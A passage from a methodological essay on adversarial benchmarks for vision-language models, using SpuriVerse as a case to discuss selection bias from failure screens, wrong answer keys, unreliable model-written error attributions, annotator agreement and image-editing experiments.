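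These are good reasons to collect failures to find out what goes wrong, but they don't justify using the resulting benchmark to rank the source model against other models.

### Ways to reduce the distortion

One remedy is to pool errors from several source models. If the builder in the earlier example pools the errors of A and B, the benchmark has 15 questions and each model gets five right, so their scores are correctly equal again. But a third, equally good model, C, might miss the five questions that both A and B miss and five others that never entered the pool. C would then score 10 out of 15, or 67%, twice the score of A or B. Pooling is fair for comparing the source models with each other, but it inflates the scores of models tested later. The same problem affects benchmarks that keep only questions every current model fails. The models used for screening score near zero by construction,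 and part of a newer model's lead may exist only because it wasn't used in the screening.

Phang and colleagues expected that using several filters together would spread the penalty but not reduce the surplus of disputed items, which every filter produced. They advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a benchmark's difficulty by its source model's score.

To deal with flukes, the builder asks each question several times, keeps the ones the model repeatedly fails, and reports the score from a fresh run. However, this repeated sampling increases the penalty on the source model. In the example above, accuracy on the next try was 38% after one failure and 10% after three.

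GPT-4o scored 82.18% on a matched random sample, which serves as a baseline, and 17.26% on the anchor items, a gap of 65 percentage points. Yang and colleagues take the gaps across all 15 models as a sign that the cues make the items difficult, but selection produces large gaps even without cues. The imaginary model with 1,000 questions scored 86.5% overall and 38% on its own past errors. The random sample shows that GPT-4o can handle this sort of material, but its questions did not go through the same failure screen. A better control would be a random sample of the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o did *not* attribute to a cue. If other models did worse on the anchor items than on those errors, selection by GPT-4o's failures alone could not explain the difference.

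It is sometimes possible to work back from a hard test to accuracy on the original data. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, sort the items into levels of difficulty, according to how often a range of earlier models got each item wrong. They then weight the accuracy at each level by how common that level was in the original data:

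original accuracy = sum over levels h of (share of original items at level h × accuracy at level h)

They tried this with small image datasets. In one case, half of the test images were especially hard, and a network scored 69.05% on the test. The formula gave an estimate of 76.42% for the original data, close to the network's actual score of 76.69%. The method works only if the hard items are a fair sample of the original items at the same level of difficulty. When the team also evened out the number of images per class, one estimate was nearly four points too high. SpuriVerse departs much further from this condition because its reviewers chose items for their apparent cues. Reweighting by difficulty alone would not turn a score on its anchor items into an estimate of accuracy on the original 55,911 questions.

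## Observed errors: wrong answer keys among the failures

Asking a model the same question several times filters out chance failures, but not questions whose recorded answer is wrong. A model that consistently answers such a question correctly is marked wrong every time.

Wrong answer keys are especially troublesome in a search for misleading cues because they can make a correct answer look like reliance on a cue. If a photo shows a person under an umbrella in real rain, but the key mistakenly says "a sunny day", GPT-4o's answer of "heavy rain" is recorded as an error that looks exactly like reliance on the umbrella. This confusion can easily arise because umbrellas usually do go with rain, so the correct answer for an ordinary photo is also the one the cue suggests.

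### Why stronger models make it worse

Let π be the share of wrong keys in the whole pool, c the share of wrongly keyed items that survive the failure screen, and f the share of all items that survive. In a pool of N items, πcN survivors have wrong keys and fN items survive in total. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is therefore

θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

Guo uses this formula to study failure screens. If a is the model's accuracy on correctly keyed items, then

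f = πc + (1 − π)(1 − a)

Take 1,000 questions with π = 5% and c = 80%. Fifty questions have wrong keys, and the model "fails" 40 of them. (On the other ten it happens to match the key.) The rest depends on how good the model is:

| Accuracy on correctly keyed questions | Genuine errors | Failures with a wrong key | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| 98% | 19 | 40 | 68% |

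As the model improves, it makes fewer genuine errors, but the 40 wrong answer keys remain among its failures. A builder who switches to a stronger source model to get harder questions will therefore get a larger share of questions with wrong keys.

With the same π and c, wrong keys would account for about 2,240 (20%) of the 11,225 errors that GPT-4o made on SpuriVerse's source questions, more than the 1,717 errors attributed to cues. Both π and c are assumptions here, but even a much lower rate of wrong keys would leave hundreds for the later steps to catch.

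### Measurements on relabelled photos

Measuring θ directly requires a pool with checked labels. Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos. For ReImageNet, annotators drew boxes around the noticeable objects and named them. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet and counted an original label as wrong if its class was not among the boxed objects. By this standard, 11.1% of the labels are wrong.

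Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the photos and combined their failures into hundreds of screens. Wrong labels made up 28% of the photos that a single ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main group misclassified. Another 26% of this second set had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name an object in the photo and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled photos of one object, which is what a builder of a hard test wants.

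About 3.75% of the photos survived this strictest screen, so the formula gives

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

The strict failure screen, which keeps photos that all 66 classifiers got wrong, kept only a fifth of the wrongly labelled photos but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Guo also ranked the photos by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label, a standard way of finding label errors. Of the lowest-ranked photos, taking as many as the screen kept, 58% had wrong labels. The screen thus finds label errors about as well as the standard method, but a benchmark builder keeps the photos the screen selects.

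Whether a label is wrong is partly a matter of judgement. Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet or ReaL, only 3,008 are wrong according to both. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but by either standard, wrong labels are more common on the photos that every classifier missed. According to ReaL, 69% of the labels on those photos are wrong, compared with 15.7% of all labels.

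### A curve for predicting wrong labels

Guo found that the share of wrong labels depends mostly on how few photos survive, and much less on how the builder made the screen strict. The fitted curve has the form

θ ≈ π × A × f^(−k)

For screens that require more models to fail, A is about 1.48 and k is about 0.42, so θ is multiplied by 1.34 each time the share of survivors halves. For screens that require one model to fail on more views of the photo, θ is multiplied by 1.49 with each halving.

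Guo fitted the curve to one family of classifiers and tested it on two others, where it was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Further tests replayed the rules of published benchmarks on ImageNet's own photos or used ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of 10,000 photos gathered in the same way:

| Screen | Wrong labels predicted | Wrong labels measured |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule (four models all fail) | 41.5% | 41.4% |
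| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| All 66 classifiers fail on ImageNet-V2 | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The curve predicts very poorly for ImageNet-A's rule because the classifier may choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. This restriction prevents many confusions, about equally for correct and incorrect labels. The screen looks strict because fewer photos survive it, but it is no better at singling out wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction came within four points.

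The curve is wrong in the other direction on CIFAR-10, a set of small, easy images where only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The best classifiers there rarely miss a correctly labelled image, much like the 98% model in the example above. One of the strictest screens left 13 images, seven of them with wrong labels. A builder with a new pool can use the curve as a warning, but needs a labelled sample of survivors for a reliable figure.

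### Released benchmarks and model judges

These replays don't show how many wrong labels the released benchmarks contain, because the benchmarks' builders also cleaned the filtered items by hand. Taesiri and colleagues removed 2,280 images with debatable labels from ImageNet-Hard and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo matched about half of the benchmark to the relabelled ImageNet photos. For 32% of the matched images with a settled annotation, every answer that ImageNet-Hard accepts was wrong.

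ImageNet-A had a much lower estimated error rate. One volunteer, who saw the labels but no model's answers, judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The builders probably removed most of the extra errors when they made the final selection by hand. The estimate is rough because the volunteer could not decide on 60 of the 200 images and missed four of 14 known errors in a separate check.

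Guo also asked two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. Precision is the share of their rejections that were right, and recall is the share of the wrong labels that they found:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet photos | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Photos that eight classifiers all miss | 0.83 | 0.66 |
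| Photos selected by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other images | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last two rows use the volunteer's labels as the standard, and the others use ReImageNet. On ImageNet-A, the judges found only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer called wrong. A builder who tested such judges on one set of images and trusted them on another could miss nearly every wrong label.

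### Disputed answers to questions about photos

SpuriVerse starts from questions about photos, so the disputed answers that Guo counted in VQA v2 are a closer comparison than wrong labels in ImageNet. The ImageNet curve predicted the share of disputed answers among the questions left after various screens to within 1.6 points on average. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, and how often answers are disputed depends heavily on the type of question. Among the questions that all six models failed, only 1% of the yes-or-no answers were disputed, compared with 52% of the numbers and 79% of the other answers. Multiple-choice questions like SpuriVerse's presumably fall in between, since the options rule out many alternative wordings.

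VQA-CE, a benchmark drawn from the same questions, filters them with shortcut rules instead of a model. The rules come from the training questions, and the benchmark keeps the test questions that the rules get wrong. This looks directly for spurious correlations, but 40.2% of the answers it keeps are disputed, about twice the share in VQA v2 as a whole. AdVQA avoided the problem, probably because at least two people had to confirm that each question could be answered from the photo.

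### The effect on scores and rankings

Wrong labels change scores more than rankings. When Guo added the correct classes to ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But this scoring still gives credit for matching a wrong label. When only classes present in the photo counted, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% on the photos that contain at least one ImageNet class. Of the model's former errors, 26% became correct, but 13% of its former successes became errors because it had named things that weren't there. The top ten models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

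Conclusions about a whole type of model can be less stable. Guo used ordinary ImageNet accuracy to predict how well models that match images with text, such as CLIP, would do on ImageNet-Hard. They scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. But the model judges made some of these corrections, and on the half that people had relabelled, the shortfall shrank but did not disappear.

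### Flawed exam questions

Physics benchmarks have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong recent model, on 502 questions from four benchmarks. The benchmarks' graders rejected its answers to 250 of them. Doctoral students in physics reviewed these rejections and attributed 143 to a flawed question or key, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

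Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders kept only questions that every model they tried had failed, had an especially high rate of flawed questions. The grader rejected the model's answers to 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, and reviewers found 86 of those 98 questions flawed. Even if all the other questions are sound, 43% of this pool is flawed. The high θ here reflects a high π, perhaps because the builders' screen for model failures had already concentrated the flawed questions.

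The reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which could have made them less likely to attribute a failure to the model. Two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that both examined. In 34 of these cases, they disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, so they disagreed about whether the model was at fault in at most 22.

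The corrected scores should also be interpreted carefully. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the flawed questions were removed, but the reviewers had looked for flaws only among failures. Deleting any 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would raise 47.3% to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives better evidence because experts reviewed every question, not just the failures. They found flaws in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

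*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave twelve models 3,076 medical exam questions and found 107 on which none matched the answer key. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Another model then checked the keys without seeing the twelve models' answers, and a second review tried to defend each key it had rejected. Objections to 65 of the 107 questions survived, compared with none to 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. No clinician has confirmed the objections, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so the 65 are only suspected errors. Only 18 of the objections were that the key was plainly wrong. Most of the others were that the question was ambiguous or that another option was equally defensible.

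### Finding suspect keys from the pattern of answers

Every model misses some wrongly keyed questions, but on others the weaker models match the key by luck or by making the same mistake. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-takers together with the properties of each question. For a model of ability s,

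P(model matches the key) = g + (u − g) × σ(a(s − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, g is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and u is the chance that a very strong one does. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with u = 1 and once with u = 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, and the question is suspect.

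They applied this method to 114 models and nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test reward models (models that rate answers). Of the 200 most suspect items, excluding those where the better answer is a matter of taste, 95% had wrong answer keys. Most of the verdicts behind this figure came from a language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the tested models.

The method left out 27 items that every generative model had missed, because it can't fit an item with no variation. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste.

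The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose answers experts had validated. Weak models seemed to guess on these questions, while strong models agreed on a tempting wrong option. A cue that misleads strong models more than weak ones would produce the same pattern. We can't tell from the models' answers alone whether the key is wrong or the question misled them, so someone has to look at the question.

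### Whether a counterfactual test removes wrong keys

A cue edit may guard against wrong answer keys, depending on what the tester edits. The reasoning is that an error in the key should not depend on whether the photo contains an umbrella.

Suppose the photo clearly shows rain, the answer key is "sunny", and the tester edits the photo to remove the umbrella. The edited photo still shows rain, so the model answers "rainy" both times and gets no credit for either answer. The cue's effect is zero, and the test correctly rejects the item.

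The counterfactual test is a weaker safeguard when the umbrella is the best evidence of the weather in the photo. If the answer key is "cloudy", a model can reasonably answer "rainy" with the umbrella and "cloudy" without it. The test then confirms that the model relies on the umbrella, although its original answer may not have been a mistake.

Yang and colleagues generated new scenes from the recorded answer instead of editing the original photos. For the rainy photo with the wrong key, these would be sunny scenes with and without an umbrella, so the key is correct for the new images. If umbrellas mislead any of the three test models by 30 points, the item passes, and the original photo enters the benchmark with its wrong key. The experiment has then shown that umbrellas can mislead a model, but the benchmark uses this to explain an error on the original photo that never happened.

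The two human reviewers are the main defence against wrong answer keys, and they probably caught many. But if they missed 19 among the 194 items they accepted, and those items passed the image test half as often as the others, about six would remain, or 5% of the 124 anchor items. These would make the anchor items look harder than the generated images, a difference that Yang and colleagues attribute to the generated images' simpler scenes.

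When an item has a wrong key, making variants of it can repeat the error. Four of the 27 items that every generative model missed in Land and Bikel's audit were versions of one fraction problem, all with the same error in the preferred solution. Another inherited error is in a problem about two neighbours who each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The key gives 150 apples, and the correct total of 240 isn't among the options. If a tester changed only the neighbours' names and copied the key, every variant would have the wrong answer too.

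### Relabelling and reporting

The most direct remedy is to have people answer the surviving questions again without seeing the key or any model's answer. The set should also include some questions the models got right, so that the annotators can't assume something is wrong. These questions are also needed to correct the scores, since a model's answer can match a wrong key.

Hard questions remain even after such a check. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing just the labelled class. Models not used in the screening scored 22% on the 5,735 photos and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on all ImageNet photos. This filter discards more than nine in ten of the missed photos, many of them correctly labelled but showing several objects.

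When a question is ambiguous, a second label may only replace one arbitrary choice with another, so it is better to accept several answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend this for medical questions, with clinicians writing the answer keys. In a benchmark of misleading cues, an item should be dropped if the answer the cue suggests is acceptable, because a model that gives that answer has made no error.

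The builder should publish the share of wrong keys among the surviving items alongside the models' scores. For a large benchmark, a random sample is enough. If annotators find 20 wrong keys in a sample of 200, the estimate is 10%, give or take about four points. Model judges can help decide which items people check first, but their recall varies too much for them to estimate the share on their own. SpuriVerse doesn't need a sample, because a few annotators could check all 124 anchor items in an afternoon.

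## Judgement: asking models and people what caused an error

Even when the answer key is right, a wrong answer can have many causes. An *attribution* is a judgement, by a person or a model, about which cue caused an error. For example, someone might say that GPT-4o answered "heavy rain" because of the umbrella. This gives the builder a specific cue to test, which helps because a photo contains too many features to edit one by one. The attribution is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

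### The wording of SpuriVerse's prompt

Yang and colleagues first told GPT-4o to determine whether spurious correlations were the main cause of an error. But before asking for the top two cues, they added, "The error is most likely due to spurious correlation."

By that point the prompt already assumes that misleading cues in the photo caused the error. It doesn't offer GPT-4o the option of replying that the answer key is wrong, that the sunlight is hard to see, or that no cue stands out. Most photos contain something that fits the wrong answer, so a model that has to list two cues can nearly always find them. GPT-4o is also given the wrong answer, "heavy rain", so it only has to look for things that people associate with rain.

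GPT-4o attributed only 1,717 of its 11,225 errors to cues, which is surprising because the published prompt gives it no way to decline. Yang and colleagues do not explain why the other 9,508 errors were not attributed to cues. GPT-4o may sometimes have rejected the prompt's premise anyway. Another team that reused the prompt might get a very different share.

The two human reviewers rejected 89% of GPT-4o's attributions, so by their judgement its precision was low. Its recall, the share of all cue-driven errors that it identified, is unknown because the reviewers saw only the errors that GPT-4o had attributed to cues. If 2% of the other 9,508 errors came from cues, GPT-4o missed about 190 of them, roughly as many as the reviewers accepted. Reviewing a sample of those other errors would have given a rough estimate of how many it missed. For example, if the reviewers had found four cue-driven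 errors in a sample of 200, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 5%, or from roughly 50 to 480 missed errors.

A better prompt would list several possible causes in random order and allow the answer "none of these". To measure how often a prompt produces false positives, the builder can take questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, record a wrong option as its choice, and ask for the cause. Any cue named in response is a false positive, because GPT-4o did not make the error.

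### A model explaining its own errors

GPT-4o made the errors and was also the first to explain them. The prompt attributes each error only to "a Large Multi-modal Model", so GPT-4o was not told that the errors were its own.

Telling it would not have solved the problem. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces an explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may not draw on whatever produced that answer. An explanation that left out the umbrella would not rule it out as a cause either, since a model can use a feature without mentioning it.

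If the source model is also the explainer, it has the same weaknesses in both roles. If GPT-4o can't make out the sunlight in a photo, it can't easily report that it missed the sunlight, and the umbrella becomes the obvious explanation. It is also likely to suggest the umbrella if it links umbrellas with rain strongly enough to misjudge the weather.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt such explanations. Models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, a request for an explanation can change the answer itself, and models may invent reasons or agree with what the user seems to believe. The second reason doesn't apply to SpuriVerse, because GPT-4o had chosen its answers before anyone asked for a cause. The third applies strongly, because the prompt gave GPT-4o a view to agree with.

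Models seem ready to accept blame. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell an author's age from a text, then revealed the true age and asked the models to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. The researchers treat these explanations as plausible text, not as a record of how the models decided. The revealed answers were correct, so the models had little reason to object. If the answer key were wrong, the same readiness to accept blame would hide the mistake.

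Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations eliminated 11% to 36.5% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model being explained. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. But such an edit can also change the correct answer. For example, changing sunshine to rain would change a model's answer about the weather without showing whether the umbrella affects that answer. Overall, models' explanations seem useful for deciding what to test, but too unreliable to replace the test.

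### Judges that barely use the photo

A vision-language model may be a poor substitute for the human reviewers, because it may make little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

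The judges mostly preferred the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, facts or context. When people also preferred that answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When people preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the photo doesn't show. The judge chose an answer with an invented name, although the same model correctly replied that the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly. Length explains only part of this preference. The gap between GPT-4o's two agreement rates was 59.0 points overall and still 44.6 points among pairs of similar length.

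Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into a reference answer. This raised GPT-4o's overall agreement with people to 75.8%, but its agreement was still only 45.3% when people preferred the less informative answer.

Judging attributions is a different task, but the same bias would do harm there, because "The umbrella and the dark pavement suggest rain" is more informative than "no clear cue", whether or not it is true. A simple check is to ask for the attribution again without the photo. If GPT-4o still names an umbrella after seeing only the question and the two answers, it is probably repeating a common association. The umbrella may still have caused the error, but GPT-4o's judgement adds little evidence that it did.

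### Sorting errors into set causes

Some builders decide on the possible causes in advance. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MM-SpuBench* from photos that CLIP had misclassified. They kept a photo only if CLIP ranked the correct class fairly high but not among its first few guesses (for example, outside the top three but within the top 20). This was meant to exclude photos that were mislabelled or had too little information to classify. They then gave GPT-4V, a predecessor of GPT-4o, the photo, the correct label and CLIP's wrong guesses. GPT-4V had to choose one or two of nine types of spurious correlation, such as background, lighting or relative size. As in SpuriVerse, the prompt assumed that a spurious correlation was involved, and "none" was not an option.

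GPT-4V also wrote the benchmark's 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues describe these as questions about which feature is best for identifying an object, and object that a model might answer with a spurious feature but still use a core feature to recognise the object. This is a sound objection to any test that asks a model what it would use.

However, the example that Ye, Zheng and colleagues give tests what a model sees in a photo, not how it reports on its own reasoning. A person holds a boot over a sink, near a large bottle of mouthwash, and the question is what item is being held upright next to the hygiene products. The options include "a footwear object" and "a container for liquids". A model that chooses the container has made a mistake about the photo, but it may have misread the question as being about the mouthwash, since GPT-4V had instructions not to name the main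 object. The team did not remove the mouthwash to see whether the answer changed.

If GPT-4V correctly identified the causes of the errors, telling a model the type of spurious correlation should help it. Three of the six commercial models did better when given this information and asked to reason step by step, but the other three did worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped by ten points. Because the test added the information and the request together, it is only weak evidence against GPT-4V's labels. GPT-4V had the highest score, perhaps partly because it had written the questions.

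Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, have better grounds for naming a main cause because they built the test around it. In one of their four tasks, they edited photos to remove an object that usually accompanies another, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and then asked about the missing object. A language model read each wrong answer, together with the reasoning that the tested model had written out, and sorted it into one of three narrower causes:

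| What suggested the missing object | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| An object it is usually part of | 26.9% |
| An activity that usually involves it | 33.2% |
| The scene as a whole | 34.8% |
| Unclassifiable | 5.1% |

Zhou and colleagues take the small share of unclassifiable errors as a sign that their categories cover most errors. But in their sorting prompt, they state that associations between objects drove the error and ask only which kind.

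Zhou and colleagues' own results suggest that the wording of a question can also cause errors. On average, models were right 57.8% of the time when asked directly about the missing object. They were right only 31.6% of the time when asked to choose between that object and something absurd, such as wheels or chicken wings, where the correct reply was "neither". Another question asks about the texture of a wok's handle, which the team had removed from the photo. A model may describe the handle only because the question implies that it is there, but the sorting prompt has no category for that. The human checks the team describes covered the images and questions, not the causes assigned to the errors.

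### Finding associations without starting from errors

Cues can also come from a model's general associations. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, studied models like CLIP that score how well a photo matches a phrase. They start with a collection of photos that all fit the phrase. One model writes a caption for each photo, and another lists the objects and descriptions in the captions. The model under study then ranks the photos by how well they match the phrase, and the team calculates for each feature

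over-representation = share of top-ranked photos with the feature − share of all photos with the feature

To look for the umbrella cue, a builder would collect photos that all show rain and rank them by how well they match "a rainy day". If umbrellas appear in 10% of all the photos but 40% of the top-ranked ones, they are over-represented by 30 percentage points. This suggests a cue, but the photos with umbrellas may also show heavier rain, so the builder still needs a cue edit.

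The captions will contain mistakes. Let α be the share of real umbrellas that the captions mention, and β the share of photos without an umbrella whose captions mention one anyway. Parent and colleagues show that, on average,

measured over-representation = (α − β) × true over-representation

With α = 0.60 and β = 0.05, the 30 points shrink to 16.5, but the direction is still right. This holds for any captioning model that does better than chance, provided α and β are the same for the top-ranked photos as for the rest. They may differ if the captioning model also associates umbrellas with rain, since it may then falsely report more of them in the rainiest photos. Suppose umbrellas appear in 10% of both sets, but β is 0.15 for the top-ranked photos and 0.05 overall. The captions would then mention umbrellas in 19.5% of the top-ranked photos and 10.5% of all photos, a nine-point difference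 even though the true rates are equal. The team got similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring, but models trained on similar data may share this error.

In a collection of faces, the model AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher as matches for "person". Smiles were over-represented by 12.3 points in that collection and by 6.0 points in a second one. The team could compare 15 associations across the two collections, and 14 had the same direction in both.

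This method needs no answer key and no errors, so it avoids wrong keys and doesn't depend on one source model's mistakes. It can also find cues that have not yet caused an error in any benchmark. But it doesn't show whether an association leads to wrong answers, and Parent and colleagues leave people to judge whether the association is harmful or relevant.

### A protocol for human annotators

Human reviewers can make the same mistake as GPT-4o if their only choice is whether a proposed cue sounds plausible. They should choose between rival explanations, each of which suggests a different check:

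| Explanation | The umbrella photo | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | It is raining | Have other people answer the question |
| Ambiguity | No sky or shadow is visible | See whether people's answers divide |
| Failure to see | The only sunlight is a small patch in a corner | Enlarge the patch and ask again |
| Missing knowledge | The only clue is a weather symbol that the model doesn't know | Ask what the symbol means |
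| Cue | The sunshine is obvious, and the umbrella suggests rain | Make a cue edit |

Annotators also need a "can't tell" option. They should be able to give a second choice as well, because causes can combine. For example, a model may rely on the umbrella because the sunlight is hard to see.

Annotators should first answer the question without seeing the key, then see the model's answer and describe any cue in their own words, and only then see the model's suggestion. SpuriVerse's reviewers could load GPT-4o's suggestions at the start, which may have made them less likely to think of other causes. Annotators should also record their judgements before seeing any results from the images.

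Hidden control items help measure how often annotators make mistakes. Some should include a sham attribution, which attributes the model's answer to an object in the photo that the builder knows had no effect on it. Suppose that reviewers accept 5% of the sham attributions and all of the correct ones. If they accept 194 of 1,717 real attributions, as SpuriVerse's reviewers did, we can estimate that about 114 are correct and 80 are only plausible. Other controls should include a deliberately wrong answer key, or a cue confirmed by an earlier experiment, to measure how many of each the annotators miss.

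### Agreement when most items are rejected

At least two annotators should judge every item independently before discussing any. Yang and colleagues report that their two reviewers worked "with agreement", but give no agreement rate, and the phrase could mean that the reviewers settled their differences by talking.

A raw percentage would not have been enough anyway. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, judge 1,000 attributions and each accepts 100, close to the rate in SpuriVerse:

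| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 20 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 80 | 820 |

They agree on 840 items, or 84%, which sounds good. But if each had accepted 100 items at random, they would still have agreed on about 820, because both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

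The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two hardly agree about which attributions to accept. B rejected 80 of the 100 that A accepted. If both had accepted the same 70 items and each had accepted 30 that the other rejected, raw agreement would have risen only to 94%, but kappa would have risen to 0.67. The builder should also publish the full table of counts, since kappa depends on how common acceptance is.

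Two annotators can agree on a wrong attribution because they both find the same story convincing. Attributions with low agreement can still be useful if an experiment tests them. At SpuriVerse's prices, images for all 1,717 of GPT-4o's attributions would have cost about $2,750, though people would also have had to check them. A builder could therefore test every attribution that at least one annotator accepts, which in the example above would mean testing 180 items instead of 20.

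## Experiments on images: making variants with and without the cue

To test an attribution, a builder needs images that differ in the cue. The easiest source is existing photos, some with the cue and some without.

### Comparing existing photos

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated this comparison. For an object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it, and further prompts remove unsuitable ones, such as sunlight, which an object detector can't easily find. The detector scores every photo for each remaining cue. *SpurLens* then uses the highest-scoring photos as cue-present images and the lowest-scoring as cue-absent ones, and asks a vision-language model in three different wordings whether it sees a hydrant.

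Llama 3.2 was more likely to report a hydrant in a street scene, whether or not one was there. When the image contained a hydrant, the model recognised it in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of unusual places, such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random photos. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos, when the strongest cue for each object was present, and 67.6% when that cue was absent.

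These gaps may have other causes. Hydrants in warehouses may be smaller, darker or partly hidden. Suppose that a model recognises 98% of large hydrants and 70% of small ones and ignores the road completely. If 90% of the hydrants near roads are large, but only 40% of the others are, we get

near a road: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 95%

elsewhere: 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 70% ≈ 81%

A model that does not rely on the road would therefore show a gap of 14 points, about the size of the real one. Comparing only hydrants of similar size would remove this confounder, but a tester can match photos only on features that somebody has measured.

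People agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 93% of the COCO photos they checked. The detector therefore sorted most of these photos correctly, but the photos with the cue may still differ from those without it in other ways. Hosseini and colleagues also report only the cue with the largest gap for each object, which favours cues whose gaps are partly due to chance or a confounder. The method is good for finding cues to test in an experiment, and its photos have no editing flaws.

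### Generating both scenes from descriptions

Two systems from 2023 had already used image generators to test classifiers. Dataset Interfaces generates new images of a known class in a chosen setting, and LANCE changes a detail in a photo's caption and alters the photo to match. SpuriVerse generates both scenes from scratch.

This keeps the question, the options, the correct answer and most of the description the same, but each image may still show a different woman on a different beach. Random differences like these tend to average out over many images, but systematic ones do not. The generator was trained on photos in which umbrellas usually appear with rain, so when asked to add an umbrella, it may also add clouds or soften the light. A model that predicts the weather only from the light would then do worse on the umbrella images, and the test would wrongly show that it relies on the umbrella.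 A reviewer who checks only that some sunshine is visible would approve both sets of images.

One way to catch this is to cover the umbrella, and the same area in the other images, and have people guess which set each image came from. If they do better than chance, the sets differ in something besides the umbrella.

Even in principle, some cues can't be added without making the question harder. Many of SpuriVerse's cues are conspicuous figures that draw attention away from the person the question is about. Adding a jumping figure to the middle of a scene usually leaves less room for the person in the corner, who becomes harder to see.

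### Editing one region of a photo

The alternative is to repaint one part of a real photo, which is called inpainting. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, used it to test whether models recognise an object partly by the company it keeps. In one example, a bear takes the place of a person above a pair of skis. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks an object to replace in a COCO photo (the person) and another object in the photo that often appears with it (the skis).
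2. Google's model Gemini chooses a replacement that seldom appears with the second object but would fit the space (the bear), and describes the new scene.
3. A second program outlines the person and widens the outline, so that the old shape doesn't constrain the new object. An image generator then fills the area.
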